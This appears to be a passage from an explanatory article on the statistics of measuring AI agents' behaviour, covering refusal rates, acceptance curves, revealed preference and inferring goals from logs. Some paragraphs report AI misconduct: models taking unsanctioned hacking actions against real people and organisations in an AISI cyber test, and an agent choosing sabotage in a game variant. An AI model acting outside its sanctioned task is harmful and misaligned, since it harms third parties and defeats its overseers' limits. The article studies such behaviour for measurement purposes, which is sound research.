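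When the agents competed under the standard rules, none of them ever donated, though they had many opportunities to rescue someone. The largest model was active for only 5.2 rounds per run on average, and the three smallest were active throughout, so these three made about 370 decisions while at least one other agent was inactive. In another variant, every model used the same amount of energy per token. Again, no agent donated, even when the prompt told the agents to maximize the group's energy, but none ran out of energy, so there was no one to rescue. Therefore, only the zero donation rate from the competitive setting is evidence about the agents' readiness to rescue others.

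Hansen and colleagues report how often each agent chose an action as a percentage of its decisions. This denominator is suitable for doing nothing, which was possible in every active round, but the number of decisions varied widely between agents. Under the standard competitive rules, the smaller agents each made 150 decisions over five runs, while the largest made about 26. The largest agent did nothing in 14 per cent of its decisions, or about four times. In another variant, which allowed sabotage, one agent chose sabotage in 8 per cent of its actions, or four times in about 50.

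When a model broke the format or requested an invalid action, the simulation used a fallback. Hansen and colleagues counted an average of 3.27 such errors per competitive run and 2.80 per cooperative run, and expect them to add only minor noise. That is reasonable if the errors are spread evenly across the models, but the averages combine all five agents, so they can't show whether this is the case. At the competitive rate, five runs would contain about 16 errors. If the largest model made four of them while choosing an action, and the fallback was to do nothing, those errors would account for all the rounds in which it did nothing.

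### Labels from a second model

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often have a second model label them. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that sorts passages from agent logs into ten kinds of action, such as planning, deciding and executing. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human coders reached 0.87 on 20 test sentences, and the labelling model reached 0.74 with the main human coder. The test material was sentences about agents from research papers, which are tidier than raw logs, so agreement on logs may be lower.

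Kappa does not indicate whether the labelling model finds too many refusals or too few. For that, the observer needs two other figures, which she can estimate by labelling a sample of replies herself. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the model labels as refusals. Specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as something else. The observed rate is a mixture of correct labels and false alarms:

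observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the model labels 150 of 1,000 replies as refusals, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.85, or about 11.8 per cent. As a check, 118 real refusals would produce about 106 correct labels, and the other 882 replies would produce about 44 false positives, for a total of 150.

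False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If the specificity is 95 per cent, a model that never refuses would appear to refuse 5 per cent of the time. If the observed rate is 4 per cent, the correction formula gives a negative rate, and the labels provide no evidence that any refusals occurred. The corrected rate is also less certain than the observed one, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample.

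The observer should estimate the labelling model's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model under study, because a labelling model may miss polite refusals more often than blunt ones, as OpenAI's grader did in 2025. Suppose that it labels 20 per cent of A's replies and 20 per cent of C's as refusals. If its specificity is 0.95 for both models, but its sensitivity is 0.95 for A's blunt refusals and only 0.60 for C's polite ones, the corrected refusal rates are 17 per cent for A and 27 per cent for C.

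### When a behaviour never appears

If a behaviour has probability p at each of n independent opportunities, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When it is never seen, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An observer who sees no rule-breaking in 100 independent opportunities can therefore put the rate below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

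Kimi K2.5 did not press the last button in any of its 240 trials, so the upper limit on how often a trial ends at that button is 3/240, or 1.25 per cent, for an equal mixture of the eight conditions. Each condition had only 30 trials, so the limit for any single condition is about 10 per cent. These limits do not measure how often Kimi would press the last button if asked. In the 120 trials in which it made every decision itself, it never got beyond button 9, so the experimenter never asked it to press button 12.

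The bound depends heavily on whether the decisions are independent. An agent that is active for 30 rounds in each of five runs makes 150 decisions. If it never commits sabotage and the decisions are independent, the upper limit on the chance of sabotage is 2 per cent per decision. But the decisions within a run share a history, and an agent that avoids sabotage early on may keep avoiding it simply because it did so before. If the observer assumes only that the five runs are independent of each other, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45 per cent on the chance of any sabotage in a run.

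### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Harmful actions counted in a log may not be independent either, since one run can contain several. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on cybersecurity tasks with live internet access. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the count, which AISI published on 4 August. According to Scientific American, the test included seven models, and both of Sol's actions came from one run. Mythos 5's 17 actions therefore came from the other nine runs.

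The 19 actions are not independent. Once an agent has taken one step outside its task, the next may continue the same plan, with the earlier step now part of its context. The total also depends on how the investigators separated one action from the next. Counting actions instead of runs makes the evidence for a difference between the two models look much stronger than it is. A fair coin would split 19 tosses at least as unevenly as 17 to 2 about once in 1,400 attempts, but 10 tosses at least as unevenly as 9 to 1 about once in 50. The runs may not have been fully independent either. Scientific American reports that some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

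Researchers who want to use every action can allow for the dependence between actions in the same run by resampling whole runs. Gao and colleagues resampled 32 logs of a coding agent, half of them from failed tasks. They repeatedly drew 32 logs at random, with replacement, and recalculated the result each time. In the last three turns of failed runs, 9.5 per cent of the labels were for passages in which the agent reflected on its own work, compared with 2.8 per cent in successful runs. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was wide, from 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points, even though the logs contained 2,289 labels.

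Across all seven models in AISI's test, unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. Comparing Mythos 5 with Sol requires knowing how many runs each had. If every model had about 17 runs, the rates would be 53 per cent for Mythos 5 and 6 per cent for Sol. If Mythos 5 had 60 runs and Sol had five, the rates would be 15 and 20 per cent, reversing the order. The number of runs also matters for the five models with no recorded actions. With 17 runs each, the 95 per cent upper limit for any one of them would be 16 per cent, so one of them could be more prone to such actions than Sol's rate of 6 per cent would suggest Sol is.

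The observer also needs to know how many runs each model had on each task. The technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes refers to two cyber challenges, and one may have offered more opportunities to act outside the task than the other. Run length matters for the same reason. Filters matter too, because they can block actions a model would otherwise take. AISI had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers, which are meant to prevent misuse. If another model had kept such a filter, some of its apparent restraint could have come from the filter. The best denominator would be the number of moments at which an unsanctioned action was possible and visible to the agent, but nobody can list them all on the open internet. The number of runs per model and task, reported with run length and filter settings, is a workable substitute.

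## Estimating what a model will accept

Even with the right denominator, an acceptance rate can misrepresent a model, because it also depends on what the buyers offered. Suppose one model accepts any price of at least 20 coins and another accepts only 40 or more. If a buyer offers the first model 10 and 30 coins and the second 30 and 50, each accepts half of its offers, even though the first accepts 30 coins and the second declines it.

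The observer can avoid this problem by estimating the acceptance function, which gives the probability that a model accepts an offer with particular terms. If only the price varies, a common choice is the logistic curve:

P(accept | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

Here x is the price, and the observer estimates a and b from the log. The threshold, −a/b, is the price at which the model accepts half the time. The slope b measures how sharply the model distinguishes between prices. Each extra coin multiplies the odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of declining) by e^b, and acceptance rises from 25 to 75 per cent over about 2.2/b coins. When b is very large, the curve is almost a step, as it is for the two models above. When b is close to zero, the price hardly affects acceptance and the threshold has no useful meaning.

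### Fitting a curve to eighty offers

Suppose a fifth model, E, joins the grain market, and the observer offers it each of four prices 20 times, each time in a fresh run.

| Price | Accepted | Share | Log odds | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 20 | 5% | −2.94 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 5 of 20 | 25% | −1.10 | 26.5% |
| 12 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 1.10 | 73.5% |
| 14 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 2.94 | 95.5% |

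In the formula, the logarithm of the odds equals a + bx, so the observed log odds should lie close to a straight line. They rise by 5.89 between 8 and 14 coins, or 0.98 per coin, which is a fair estimate of b. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. It gives a = −11.2 and b = 1.02, so the threshold is 11 coins. If the 80 decisions are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the threshold runs from about 10.4 to 11.6.

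E accepted half of these offers. If the observer had offered only 12 and 14 coins, E would have accepted 85 per cent, even though its tendency would have been the same. The curve also shows that E's threshold is about one coin more than a sack is worth at the end of the game, though several explanations could account for this.

The prices have to lie on both sides of the threshold. If every offer had been 14 coins, infinitely many pairs of a and b would fit the data equally well. If a model accepts every offer of 12 coins or more and none of 10 or less, the best-fitting slope is infinite and the data show only that the threshold lies between 10 and 12. The logistic curve also assumes that a higher price never makes acceptance less likely, so a model that accepts very generous offers less often than moderate ones would need a different curve.

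Measuring a model's acceptance rate at even three payoff levels can reveal differences that a single rate would miss. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), commercial models chose between a gamble and a sure option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the gamble in 84 per cent of trials when its average payoff was higher than the sure option's, 32 per cent when the averages were equal and 11 per cent when the gamble's was lower. GPT-4o mini's figures were 83, 57 and 54 per cent. The two models accepted good gambles at nearly the same rate, but GPT-4o mini accepted bad gambles almost as often as fair ones. Acceptance rates also depend on the test conditions. Kimi K2.5 took 94 per cent of the good gambles and 10 per cent of the bad ones in the study's "single" condition, compared with 74 and 26 per cent in its "memory" condition.

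### Nine offers and a changed payoff

Bin Tareaf's instrument, SILICA, used a fixed schedule of offers to estimate acceptance functions for twelve models with public weights. The August 2026 study comprises 9,115 runs in five settings: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, contributions to a common fund, a set of bargaining games, a game of requesting numbers, and a game in which agents try to agree on a name. The schedule of offers is used in one of the bargaining games, the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide 100 points and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

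In the ultimatum game, a responder who only wanted points would accept any positive offer. People often refuse low offers, and the usual estimate of the lowest they will accept is about a third of the total. This result is so well known that it probably appears many times in a model's training data. A model that refuses an offer of 20 points may therefore be responding to the game itself or reproducing behaviour described in that data.

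To separate these possibilities, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that a responder that refused received 40 points. A responder that follows the payoffs should now refuse everything below 40, while one that reproduces the human result should still stop refusing at about a third of the total. These predictions differ only for offers between about 30 and 40 points. In the original design, copies of the same model made the offers, and seven of nine models never received one in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore presented every model with offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, in twenty games each, under both sets of payoffs.

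The table sorts the twelve models by what happened to their threshold, meaning here the highest offer that a model still generally refused.

| When refusal began to pay 40 points | Models | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold where the payoffs put it | 1 | R1-Distill refused 10 to 37 in over 95% of games and accepted 40 and above |
| Threshold rose part of the way | 2 | Qwen3-14B from 25 to 33, Qwen2.5-7B from 33 to 40 |
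| Threshold fell | 2 | Qwen2.5-14B from 33 to 10, Mistral from 50 to 45 |
| Threshold stayed where it was | 3 | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 |
| Threshold appeared for the first time | 1 | Qwen3-32B, at 30 |
| No threshold | 3 | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |

Qwen3-32B is the model most likely to be relying on recall. It had no boundary in the ordinary game, but it had one close to the human figure when the payoffs changed. It still accepted 33 and 37 points, although refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where refusing earned nothing.

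Some of the classifications are debatable. Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B as falling short, but an offer of exactly 40 gives the responder the same payoff whether it accepts or refuses, so a sharp boundary there would not reduce its payoff. Mistral moved in the wrong direction, since a better reward for refusing should not make a model refuse less, but its new threshold is closer to the profitable one than its old one was.

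An overall refusal rate would have hidden most of this. When refusal is worth 40, a model that refuses everything makes the higher-value choice at six of the nine offers, even though its choices don't depend on the offer. Bin Tareaf concludes that a model shows something like a preference for certain outcomes only if it has a threshold that shifts with the payoffs, and counts one of the twelve models as meeting this standard. That count is too strict by the study's own figures, because Qwen3-14B's threshold also rose when refusal became more valuable.

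The evidence for recall is not conclusive either. Bin Tareaf asked the models separately whether they recognised the experiments, and their answers predicted none of the behaviour. A model could apply a rule such as "refuse less than a third" without remembering any study. Another clue comes from a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation earned the most in every round, so players had no reason to defect at the end. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds and then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, as players in the familiar version often do.

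R1-Distill was the only model that followed the payoffs closely and the only one trained in step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that the training was responsible, but one model is too little evidence to establish that. All twelve models were small, so the study does not show how the leading commercial models would behave.

### When the order of the options matters

SILICA also reported the 58-point fall in cooperation mentioned earlier. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds in the standard prisoner's dilemma, but in about 27 per cent when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order. Llama 3.1's cooperation fell by 40 points. Changes to the prompt's form had significant effects in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the information it gave the agents had significant effects in 56 of 111. Researchers still cannot know in advance which model will be sensitive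 to the order of the actions.

The order of a list can also mislead a researcher about the cause of a behaviour. In the naming game, agents met in pairs and each proposed a name from a list of ten. Six models agreed on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement, apparently without negotiation. But every agent had seen the list in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable replies with the first name. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, five of these models needed between 75 and 129 interactions. They still converged on a single name, so the shared order explained only how quickly they agreed.

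An observer can account for the order of the options by replacing a + bx in the acceptance function with a + bx + cz, where z is 1 if the prompt lists "accept" first and −1 if it lists "decline" first. If c were 1 for model E, its threshold would be about 10 coins with "accept" first and about 12 with "decline" first. An observer who used only one order would report one of these as E's threshold.

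In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. They asked every question in both orders and averaged out the effect of order. They also justify using the logistic curve in such a test. A language model assigns a score to every token, and if only the two permitted answers are considered, the probability of one is exactly a logistic function of the difference between their scores, divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Using the curve this way assumes that the difference changes linearly with the price or another term of the offer. Halving the temperature doubles the slope b but does not change the threshold, so two observers who used different temperatures would find different slopes in the same model.

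Buchanan and Foster gave each portfolio an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the returns vary. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means that it dislikes risk. For the five closed models they estimated β from repeated choices, and for the seven with public weights they read the scores directly. All twelve values were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

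Suppose a safer portfolio returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, and a riskier one returns 14 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. The formula values them at about 8.5 and 9.6 for the Qwen model and at 4.3 and −2.2 for Ministral, so Qwen prefers the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. The gap between the two values is almost six times as wide for Ministral, but Ministral's scores respond much less to value. At the fitted slopes, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio about 59 per cent of the time, and Ministral would choose the safer one about 65 per cent of the time. Estimating risk aversion without the slope would make Ministral look far more predictable than it is.

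When both portfolios were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one position. As Buchanan and Foster point out, this bias does no economic harm in that case, because either letter leads to the same portfolio. But the bias has its greatest effect at a threshold, which is by definition the point at which a model is nearly indifferent.

### Choices that fit some ranking

An acceptance function assumes a particular shape for the model's preferences. An older test from economics assumes much less. It checks whether any consistent ranking of the options could have produced a set of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this test to evaluate language models because it requires only the model's choices, not correct answers.

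Suppose a model has 10 coins a day to spend on grain and wool, and it spends them all. On Monday grain costs 1 coin and wool costs 2, and the model buys 2 units of grain and 4 of wool. On Tuesday grain costs 2 and wool costs 1, and it buys 4 units of grain and 2 of wool.

Tuesday's basket would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 coins on Monday. The model could have afforded it with 2 coins to spare, so its choice of Monday's basket revealed a preference for that basket. But on Tuesday, when Monday's basket would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 coins, the model chose Tuesday's basket instead. If more goods are always better, no stable ranking of baskets can produce both choices.

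The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such reversals. If one basket is revealed preferred to another, directly or through a chain of other baskets, the first must not have cost less than the budget when the model chose the second. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function, a numerical ranking in which more is better, could have produced them.

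Afriat also proposed an index of how badly a set of choices fails. For this index, a choice counts as evidence of a preference only if the rejected basket would have cost no more than a fraction e of the money spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected basket cost 8 of the 10 coins, so the contradiction disappears once e falls below 0.8, and the index is 0.8. A common interpretation is that the model wasted up to a fifth of its budget. Andrews notes objections to this interpretation and a technical flaw in the index. When a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one, the index can be 1 even though the axiom fails.

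In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing. Its average index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. Those tests used only two goods and few budgets. Such a test needs prices that change in different directions. If both goods had been cheaper on Tuesday, a model that spent all 10 coins each day could not have contradicted itself, and would have passed even by choosing at random.

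More recent results are less uniform. Andrews reports that in 2026 Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, with fewer in models that used more reasoning. According to the same review, Wen found in 2025 that giving a model a professional role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes another 2025 study, in which personas changed what models preferred but had little effect on their consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Consistency scores, like acceptance rates, should therefore be reported with the conditions under which they were measured.

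Buchanan and Foster's models did well on the simplest requirements. After correction for position, all twelve favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative. Their preferences were rarely circular, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent in only 86 per cent of the three-way comparisons that could reveal circularity. They did worse when a third portfolio, inferior to both of the others, was added. This shifted the relative odds of choosing the original two in every model, slightly in Llama 3.1 8B and drastically in Gemma 4 31B, when it should have had no effect. An irrelevant offer in the same message could similarly affect an agent's price for grain.

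High consistency makes a model's choices easier to predict, but it does not show that the model has sensible goals or even that it takes the goods into account. A model that always spends everything on grain has an index of 1, and so does one that always spends everything on whichever good the prompt names first, as long as the researcher never changes the order. Many different utility functions can also fit the same choices. Andrews cites 2025 work by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility and sometimes pursued unappealing goals.

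### Choosing a task or leaving a conversation

Other experiments let a model choose what it does without having to give something up in return. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 invented ones. *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports that helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the strongest predictors of preference in all the models tested. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty, and it was the first model with a significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy. Pairwise choices rank tasks but don't show which ones a model would accept, because a model that prefers one task to another might still accept both, or decline both if it could.

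Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, let models decline by leaving the conversation in one of three ways: calling a tool, writing a phrase, or answering an inserted question that asked whether they wanted to leave. Three open-weight models continued real conversations between users and earlier versions of ChatGPT. They left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model and method.

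Ensign and colleagues corrected these figures downwards. Models left more often when the earlier replies in the conversation came from a different model, for reasons that remain unclear, and this may have inflated the rates by a factor of up to four. The inserted question also produced false exits, which they estimated at 22 per cent. Their corrected range is 0.06 to 7 per cent. They counted conversations with at least one exit, which makes sense because a real exit ends the conversation. However, longer conversations give the model more opportunities to leave.

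Leaving differs from refusing, since a model may refuse a request and continue the conversation, or answer and then leave. Up to 13 per cent of the real conversations ended in an exit without a refusal. On a separate set of invented prompts, jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less and leave more. Exits without a refusal reached 34 per cent in one case, compared with at most 2 per cent without jailbreaks. For the tool and the phrase, these figures are estimates. Ensign and colleagues measured refusals in replies without an exit option, then multiplied the chance of no refusal by the chance of an exit for each prompt. If a model tends to refuse and leave in the same replies, the estimate will be too high.

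Whether a model leaves a conversation also depends on its instructions about leaving. Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end some conversations after tests of Claude Opus 4 showed a "robust and consistent aversion to harm". Ensign and colleagues quote the accompanying rules, which allow the model to end a conversation only as a last resort after many attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone may be at risk of suicide. A low exit rate in ordinary use could therefore reflect these rules as much as a willingness to stay. To estimate an acceptance function for conversations, a researcher would have to vary something in steps, such as how abusive the user is or what the model loses by leaving.

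### Paying fuel to spare an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) requires models to use extra fuel if they decline to run over an animal. A model drives two tractors that bring in corn. When an animal blocks the route, the program pauses and gives the model three options: drive over the animal using no extra fuel, swerve around it for a stated amount of fuel (usually 2 units), or leave the pasture for more. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision. Nine models played 30 shifts each.

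Rocks test whether the models take fuel use into account. Driving over a rock uses 10 units of fuel, and every model avoided at least 99 per cent of the rocks. A model that drives over a pig has therefore probably registered that it could have gone around.

In the standard briefing, the crew is scored on its harvest, its teamwork and its "morality", but the briefing doesn't define morality or mention animals. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over an animal in 3 of 712 encounters, and GPT-4o mini did so in 162 of 164. The table shows how five of the models responded to two changes in the briefing. One change removed the references to morality, and the other kept them but removed a section with four points about driving, such as how much fuel a move uses.

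| Model | Animals driven over, standard briefing | Without morality | Without the driving section |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 0.9–1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | no comparable run | 2.8–3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 3.6–4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.2–99.4% |

For most of these models, the rate reflects how they respond to a briefing more than a general regard for animals. Brazilek and colleagues interpret the fourth column as a sign that operating instructions can override a moral instruction. They tested eight further variants with Gemini. Neither harmless text of the same length nor any single point from the driving section restored the high rate, so the cause remains unclear. The ranking of Sonnet 5 and Gemini depends on a section that does not mention animals.

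A model's choices also affect how many more it has to make. An animal the driver spares can block the road again, so the models that spared most animals had 24 to 30 encounters per shift, while the others had 5 or 6. Brazilek and colleagues therefore treated each shift as one observation. When they counted only the first encounter with each animal, no model's rate changed by more than 5.5 percentage points. They also excluded Claude Opus 5 because a content filter left 26.5 per cent of its encounters without an answer.

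Brazilek and colleagues varied the penalty for swerving up to 8 units for six models. Sonnet 5 hit 17 per cent of the animals when the penalty was 1 unit and 38.7 per cent when it was 8. A logistic curve through these two points would put the penalty at which the model hits half the animals at about 11 units, which is an extrapolation beyond the range tested. Brazilek and colleagues stopped at 8 because above 10 the penalty for hitting a rock would be smaller than the penalty for avoiding it, and the check on understanding would no longer work.

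They also calculated elasticities, which show by what percentage a rate changes when the price rises by 1 per cent. With each such rise, the share of animals driven over increased by about half a per cent for Sonnet 5 and by more than 1 per cent for Terra. Terra's figure makes it look more price-sensitive than it was, because it began with so few deaths that a handful more produced a large percentage change. Even at the highest price it spared about 95 per cent of the animals, and the share it spared fell by only 0.026 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price.

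The elasticities are hard to interpret as a value placed on an animal's life, because fuel was never scarce. Each tractor had enough to harvest all the corn while avoiding every animal, and Terra harvested more corn than any other model while sparing nearly all the animals. No single prompt showed whether the fuel would run short. A model that still swerved when a detour took 8 units of fuel may have valued the animal highly, or may have treated the fuel as nearly worthless. To measure both on a common scale, the experiment would have to make each detour lose a set amount of corn, which the briefing told the models to maximize.

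## Explanations that the same log cannot tell apart

In *HarvestBench*, more shifts under the same rules would have given a more precise estimate of how often each model swerved, but they would not have shown whether a model valued the animals highly or the fuel very little. This is an identification problem, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data could tell the two explanations apart.

The grain market has the same problem when payment comes before delivery. Suppose a trader offers an agent two sacks of grain for 10 coins, payable in advance. Because each sack is worth 10 coins at the end, the agent gains 10 coins if the trader delivers and loses 10 if he cheats.

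Two more models, F and G, both decline. F assigns a 60 per cent probability to cheating, so it values the trade at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 coins. G assigns a 10 per cent probability, which would make the trade worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 coins, but it also has an aversion to trading equivalent to losing 11 coins, so its total is −3 coins. If the observer repeats the offer a thousand times, both models decline every time.

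She can tell them apart by making the scaffold guarantee delivery. F's expected gain is then 10 coins, so it accepts. G still declines, because 10 − 11 = −1.

Making the trade more generous works less well. With the possible loss fixed at 10 coins, F begins to accept when the possible gain reaches 15 coins and G when it reaches about 13.3. But a threshold of 15 would also fit a model that puts cheating at 10 per cent and has an aversion worth 12.5 coins. If p is the believed chance of cheating, L the possible loss and k the aversion, the threshold is

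x = (pL + k) / (1 − p)

One threshold gives the observer one equation with two unknowns, and she gets a second by changing the loss. If the trader asks for 20 coins in advance instead of 10, F's threshold rises by 15 coins and G's by about 1.

Some other explanations remain possible even after a test with guaranteed delivery. A model H might put the chance of cheating at 30 per cent but count every lost coin three times, which values the original trade at 0.7 × 10 − 3 × 0.3 × 10 = −2. H declines that trade and accepts the guaranteed one, as F does. To separate F from H, the observer could tell both that 30 per cent of traders cheat. This works only if F adopts that estimate, in which case F would value the trade at 4 coins and accept, while H would still decline.

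### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning studies the general form of this problem. A researcher observes an agent and looks for a reward function that would explain its policy, the rule that assigns an action to every situation. A reward function gives outcomes or actions a numerical score. A 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many reward functions fit the same policy. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere fits any policy, because it makes no action better than another.

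Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding a constant leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that a researcher can resolve the rest by watching an agent behave optimally in a sufficiently varied set of environments. But real agents make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this makes the ambiguity much worse.

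Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. They assume that the researcher already knows the whole policy, which is far more than a log could provide. Even so, every reward function has some planner that turns it into the observed policy. The short proof defines a planner that produces this policy no matter what reward it receives.

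C declined 12 coins for a sack worth 10. A natural explanation is that C wants coins but misjudges future prices. The theorem also allows that C wants nothing and simply declines, that it values declining itself and does what it wants, or that it hates declining but always chooses the action it values least.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, does not rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The odd explanations are short because they add almost nothing to the policy itself, whereas a sensible account of an agent's biases needs many extra details. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart that reverses both the reward and the planner and is about as simple. The claim that sensible explanations are longer than the odd ones is the least secure part of the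 argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with informal reasons, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

The rival explanations don't make an acceptance function wrong. They all fit the same policy, so a researcher who knew the entire policy could predict every choice without knowing the goal. The explanations matter because a log covers only part of the policy. For example, an observer who thinks G is distrustful will wrongly predict that it accepts a guaranteed trade.

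### Assumptions that restore identification

Inferring a goal from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as what an agent is likely to want or how well it pursues its goals. Observation alone cannot supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree, which suggests that they share them. It is less clear that the same assumptions suit a language model.

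Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes noisy rationality. The agent may choose any action, but the probability of each is proportional to exp(β × value), so mistakes that lose more value are less likely. With two options, this formula becomes the logistic curve that the observer fitted to model E. If she infers what E values from that curve, she has already assumed noisy rationality.

The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. A model that tends to pick the first option in a list will appear to value whatever the researcher put first. She can correct only for errors she has thought of. Sometimes she can build the error into the formula, as with the extra term for the order of the options, or estimate a specific bias together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that did this for short-sighted planning in people.

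The observer can also fix the model's beliefs or measure them separately. Guaranteeing delivery or stating the rate of cheating fixes them, provided that the model accepts what it reads. To measure them, the observer can ask a fresh copy of the model how likely the trader is to cheat. If a copy of G answers 10 per cent, distrust becomes a poor explanation of G's refusal, although the copy's answer may not match the estimate that influenced the decision.

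### A model that walks into walls

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues measured beliefs and values separately in a setting where the correct moves are known. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights, navigate a maze drawn in text to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step the model saw the full map and chose one of four directions. The data cover 200 attempts and 3,194 moves.

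Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs by training classifiers on its activations, and also put direct questions to it, such as whether a wall lay to its left. They inferred its values from its moves, using noisy rationality. If g is the inferred value of a position, the belief-action gap is

R = max over a′ of E[g(position after a′)] − E[g(position after a)]

where a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over all four moves, and E is the average over the positions in which the model may believe itself to be. If the model is certain where it is and moves to a square with value 1 when it could have moved to one with value 3, the gap is 2.

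The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. But the classifiers read its position less accurately after it reasoned, so the improvement does not seem to come from a more accurate representation of the maze. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly answered in a separate query that a wall blocked the way. An observer who saw only the moves would probably have concluded that the model had not noticed the wall.

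Changes in the model's preferred move during reasoning also had little to do with corrected beliefs. In the reasoning that Okcu and colleagues checked, the preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of the model's answers about the maze changed on only 14 of those occasions. The text of the reasoning had more influence. When the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the right move, the model's preference switched whenever it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its eventual move.

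The size of the gap is much less certain than these examples. In situations not used in the fitting, the inferred values predicted 29.2 per cent of moves before reasoning and only 45.2 per cent after it. Random guessing among four directions would give 25 per cent. The gap may therefore reflect a poor estimate of what the model wants as much as a failure to act on it. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in the gap could come from the fitting. They used one model and one maze, and they say their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

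### Rivals that come with language models

Economists who study people usually consider beliefs, preferences and mistakes. With a language model, the observer also has to consider that it may be following its prompt, playing a part or recalling a well-known experiment. The table lists changes that could help separate these explanations for a refusal to trade.

| Possible explanation | Change to the experiment | What the explanation predicts |
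|---|---|---|
| The model expects cheating | Guarantee delivery | It accepts |
| The model is averse to trading | Guarantee delivery | It still declines |
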